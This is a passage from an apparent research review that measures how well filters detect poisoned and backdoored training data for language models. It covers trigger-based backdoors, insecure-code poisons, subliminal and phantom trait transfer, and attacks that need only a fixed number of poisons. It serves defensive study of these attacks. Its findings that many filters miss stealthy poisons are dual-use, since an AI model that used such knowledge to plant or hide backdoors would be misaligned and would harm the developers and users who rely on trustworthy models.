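CVDD's best result corresponds to finding 38 of 98 distinct poisoned responses while discarding 65 clean ones. That is about 19 times the random rate, close to the 21 times that the one-class SVM achieved in the feature collision test on images. But CVDD found nothing in the instructions, and a defender wouldn't know in advance to look only at the responses.

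DATE flagged 40% of the poisons, but only 2% of the texts it flagged were poisons. Those figures would fit if the poisons used just five distinct instructions and DATE flagged two of them, along with about 98 clean ones.

Even CVDD's best setting would leave about 60 poisons in the data. In another test by Furukawa and Oprea, 50 poisons raised the recovery rate on the same model to 8.8%, so this filter would probably not have stopped the attack.

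In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), the defender ranks training examples by their L2 distance from the nearest test input that contains the attacker's trigger phrase, rather than from a centroid. This works only if the defender already knows the trigger. Even then, finding 42 of 50 poisons meant inspecting 1,555 examples, or more than a fifth of the training data.

### Poisons with and without a trigger

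Filters based on hidden states can work well when the poisons have something obvious in common. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets, poisoning a tenth of the data. All four backdoor attacks they used taught the model to add the same misleading text whenever a trigger appeared. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. CUBE, an earlier method that clusters hidden states, reduced the success rate to 0% in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack.

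CUBE also discarded a lot of clean data. On the WebQA dataset, its published scores imply that it removed every poisoned example and roughly a fifth of the clean ones. Accuracy on WebQA fell by 0.6 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the attack.

Zhao and colleagues propose a new method that computes the gradient each example produces in the model's output layer and flags the example if the gradient spreads evenly over many directions. The method also found every poisoned example and stopped every attack. Because it scores each example separately, it doesn't need most of the examples to be clean.

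These results don't show that the L2-norm or one-class SVM filter would have worked. CUBE looks for groups of similar examples, whereas in a one-class SVM, tightly grouped poisons can raise each other's scores and so avoid being filtered out.

Poisons without a trigger are much harder to detect. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) studied such poisons, which pair an ordinary description of a programming task with working but insecure code. Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering could reliably separate these poisons from clean examples in three code models.

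The best F1 score for spectral signatures was 0.34, with 20% of the data poisoned. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisons. Flagging every example, and so discarding the whole dataset, would have done almost as well, with a recall of 1, a precision of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33.

### Filters based on perplexity and loss

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity filter discards the least predictable examples, so it needs no class labels. It assumes that poisons read strangely, and several recent attacks break that assumption:

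- In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), poisoned responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean ones.
- Poisons were also more predictable than clean examples on average in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025).
- In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisons written-out reasoning, a threshold that removed 15% of the poisons removed 18% of the clean examples.
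- In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a perplexity filter caught 2.8%, 0% and 0% of the poisons on three tasks when set to discard less than 5% of the clean data.

The last of these also ranked examples by their loss after two passes of training on the poisoned data. The chance that a random poisoned example had a higher loss than a random clean one was 2.9% on one task and 0% on the other two. A filter that discarded the examples with the lowest loss would therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the defender would have to know to discard the lowest losses rather than the highest.

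*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used wrongly labelled poisons, which tend to have high losses. Discarding the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half the poisons, but this depended heavily on when the defender measured the loss. Removing half the poisons meant discarding 22.4% of the data when the loss was measured before fine-tuning, and 53.2% when it was measured after six passes of training.

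Simple filters can still catch attacks that are not designed to be stealthy. One example is the attack on pretraining data in *Winter Soldier* (2025), where an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every poison as low quality.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Some harmful training data contain no visible sign of the behaviour they teach, an effect Cloud and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In one example, recounted in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes became obsessed with cats too, although the data never mentioned them.

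Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) note in *Phantom Transfer* that the effect almost disappeared when the teacher was GPT-4o and the student was Qwen, a model from another company. They then developed a version that works across model families. Their teacher, prompted to admire a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, gave concise answers to ordinary instructions. They removed every answer that referred to the target, yet students trained on the rest still came to favour it.

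Draganov and colleagues tried four filters that use text embeddings. Isolation Forest, the closest to a general outlier filter, flags points that random splits of the data isolate quickly. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favourite after training on the filtered data:

| Target | Random removal of 10% | Isolation Forest | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE |
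|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 50% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| Stalin | 59% | 76% | 49% | 65% | 57% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 30% | 36% | 36% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so its standard error is roughly 7 percentage points. None of the filters was clearly better than random removal.

However, this was an unfair test of an outlier filter because every example in these datasets was a poison. Without clean examples to define what is normal, the filters had no basis for singling out the poisons. The results don't show how well the filters would detect a few such poisons in a mostly clean dataset.

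Two other tests are better evidence that individual poisons are hard to recognize. A language model that knew the target and exactly how the attack worked flagged at most 5.8% of the poisons. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on real poisons to distinguish clean data from poisons for each of four targets. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

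### Fixed poison counts and fixed removal fractions

In small image sets, the removal fraction can be too low to cover all the poisons. In very large datasets it can be too high, because the number of poisons an attack needs may not grow with the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents teaching them to produce gibberish after a trigger. For every model, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

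The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the backdoor's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack uses 200 poisons whatever the size of the dataset, and that the defender removes the most unusual 1%. Even a filter that ranked every poison above every clean example would give these results:

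| Clean examples | Examples removed | Poisons left | Clean examples lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 188 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 102 | 98 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 1,002 | 0 | 802 |

The filter can't remove enough examples from the smallest dataset to make a difference. It can remove every poisoned example from the largest, but four-fifths of the examples it discards are clean.

At the scale of pretraining, almost everything the filter discards is clean. The 250 poisons made up only 0.00016% of the text used to train the largest model. If clean documents were as long as the poisons, that dataset would contain about 155 million documents, and a filter that removed 1% of them would discard about 1.5 million to catch at most 250 poisons. If a defender wanted to check the flagged documents by hand and have at least half of them be poisons, the filter would have to flag fewer than two of every million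 clean documents.

The filter might need to find only 60% of the poisons, because removing 150 of the 250 would leave 100, and the attack failed with 100. A perplexity filter would probably find these particular poisons easily because they contain random gibberish, but fluent poisons would be harder to find.

Unlike attacks that depend on a fixed number of poisoned examples, Phantom Transfer depended for its strength on the share of the data that was poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. Adding trusted clean data would weaken an attack of this kind even if no filter could identify the poisoned examples.
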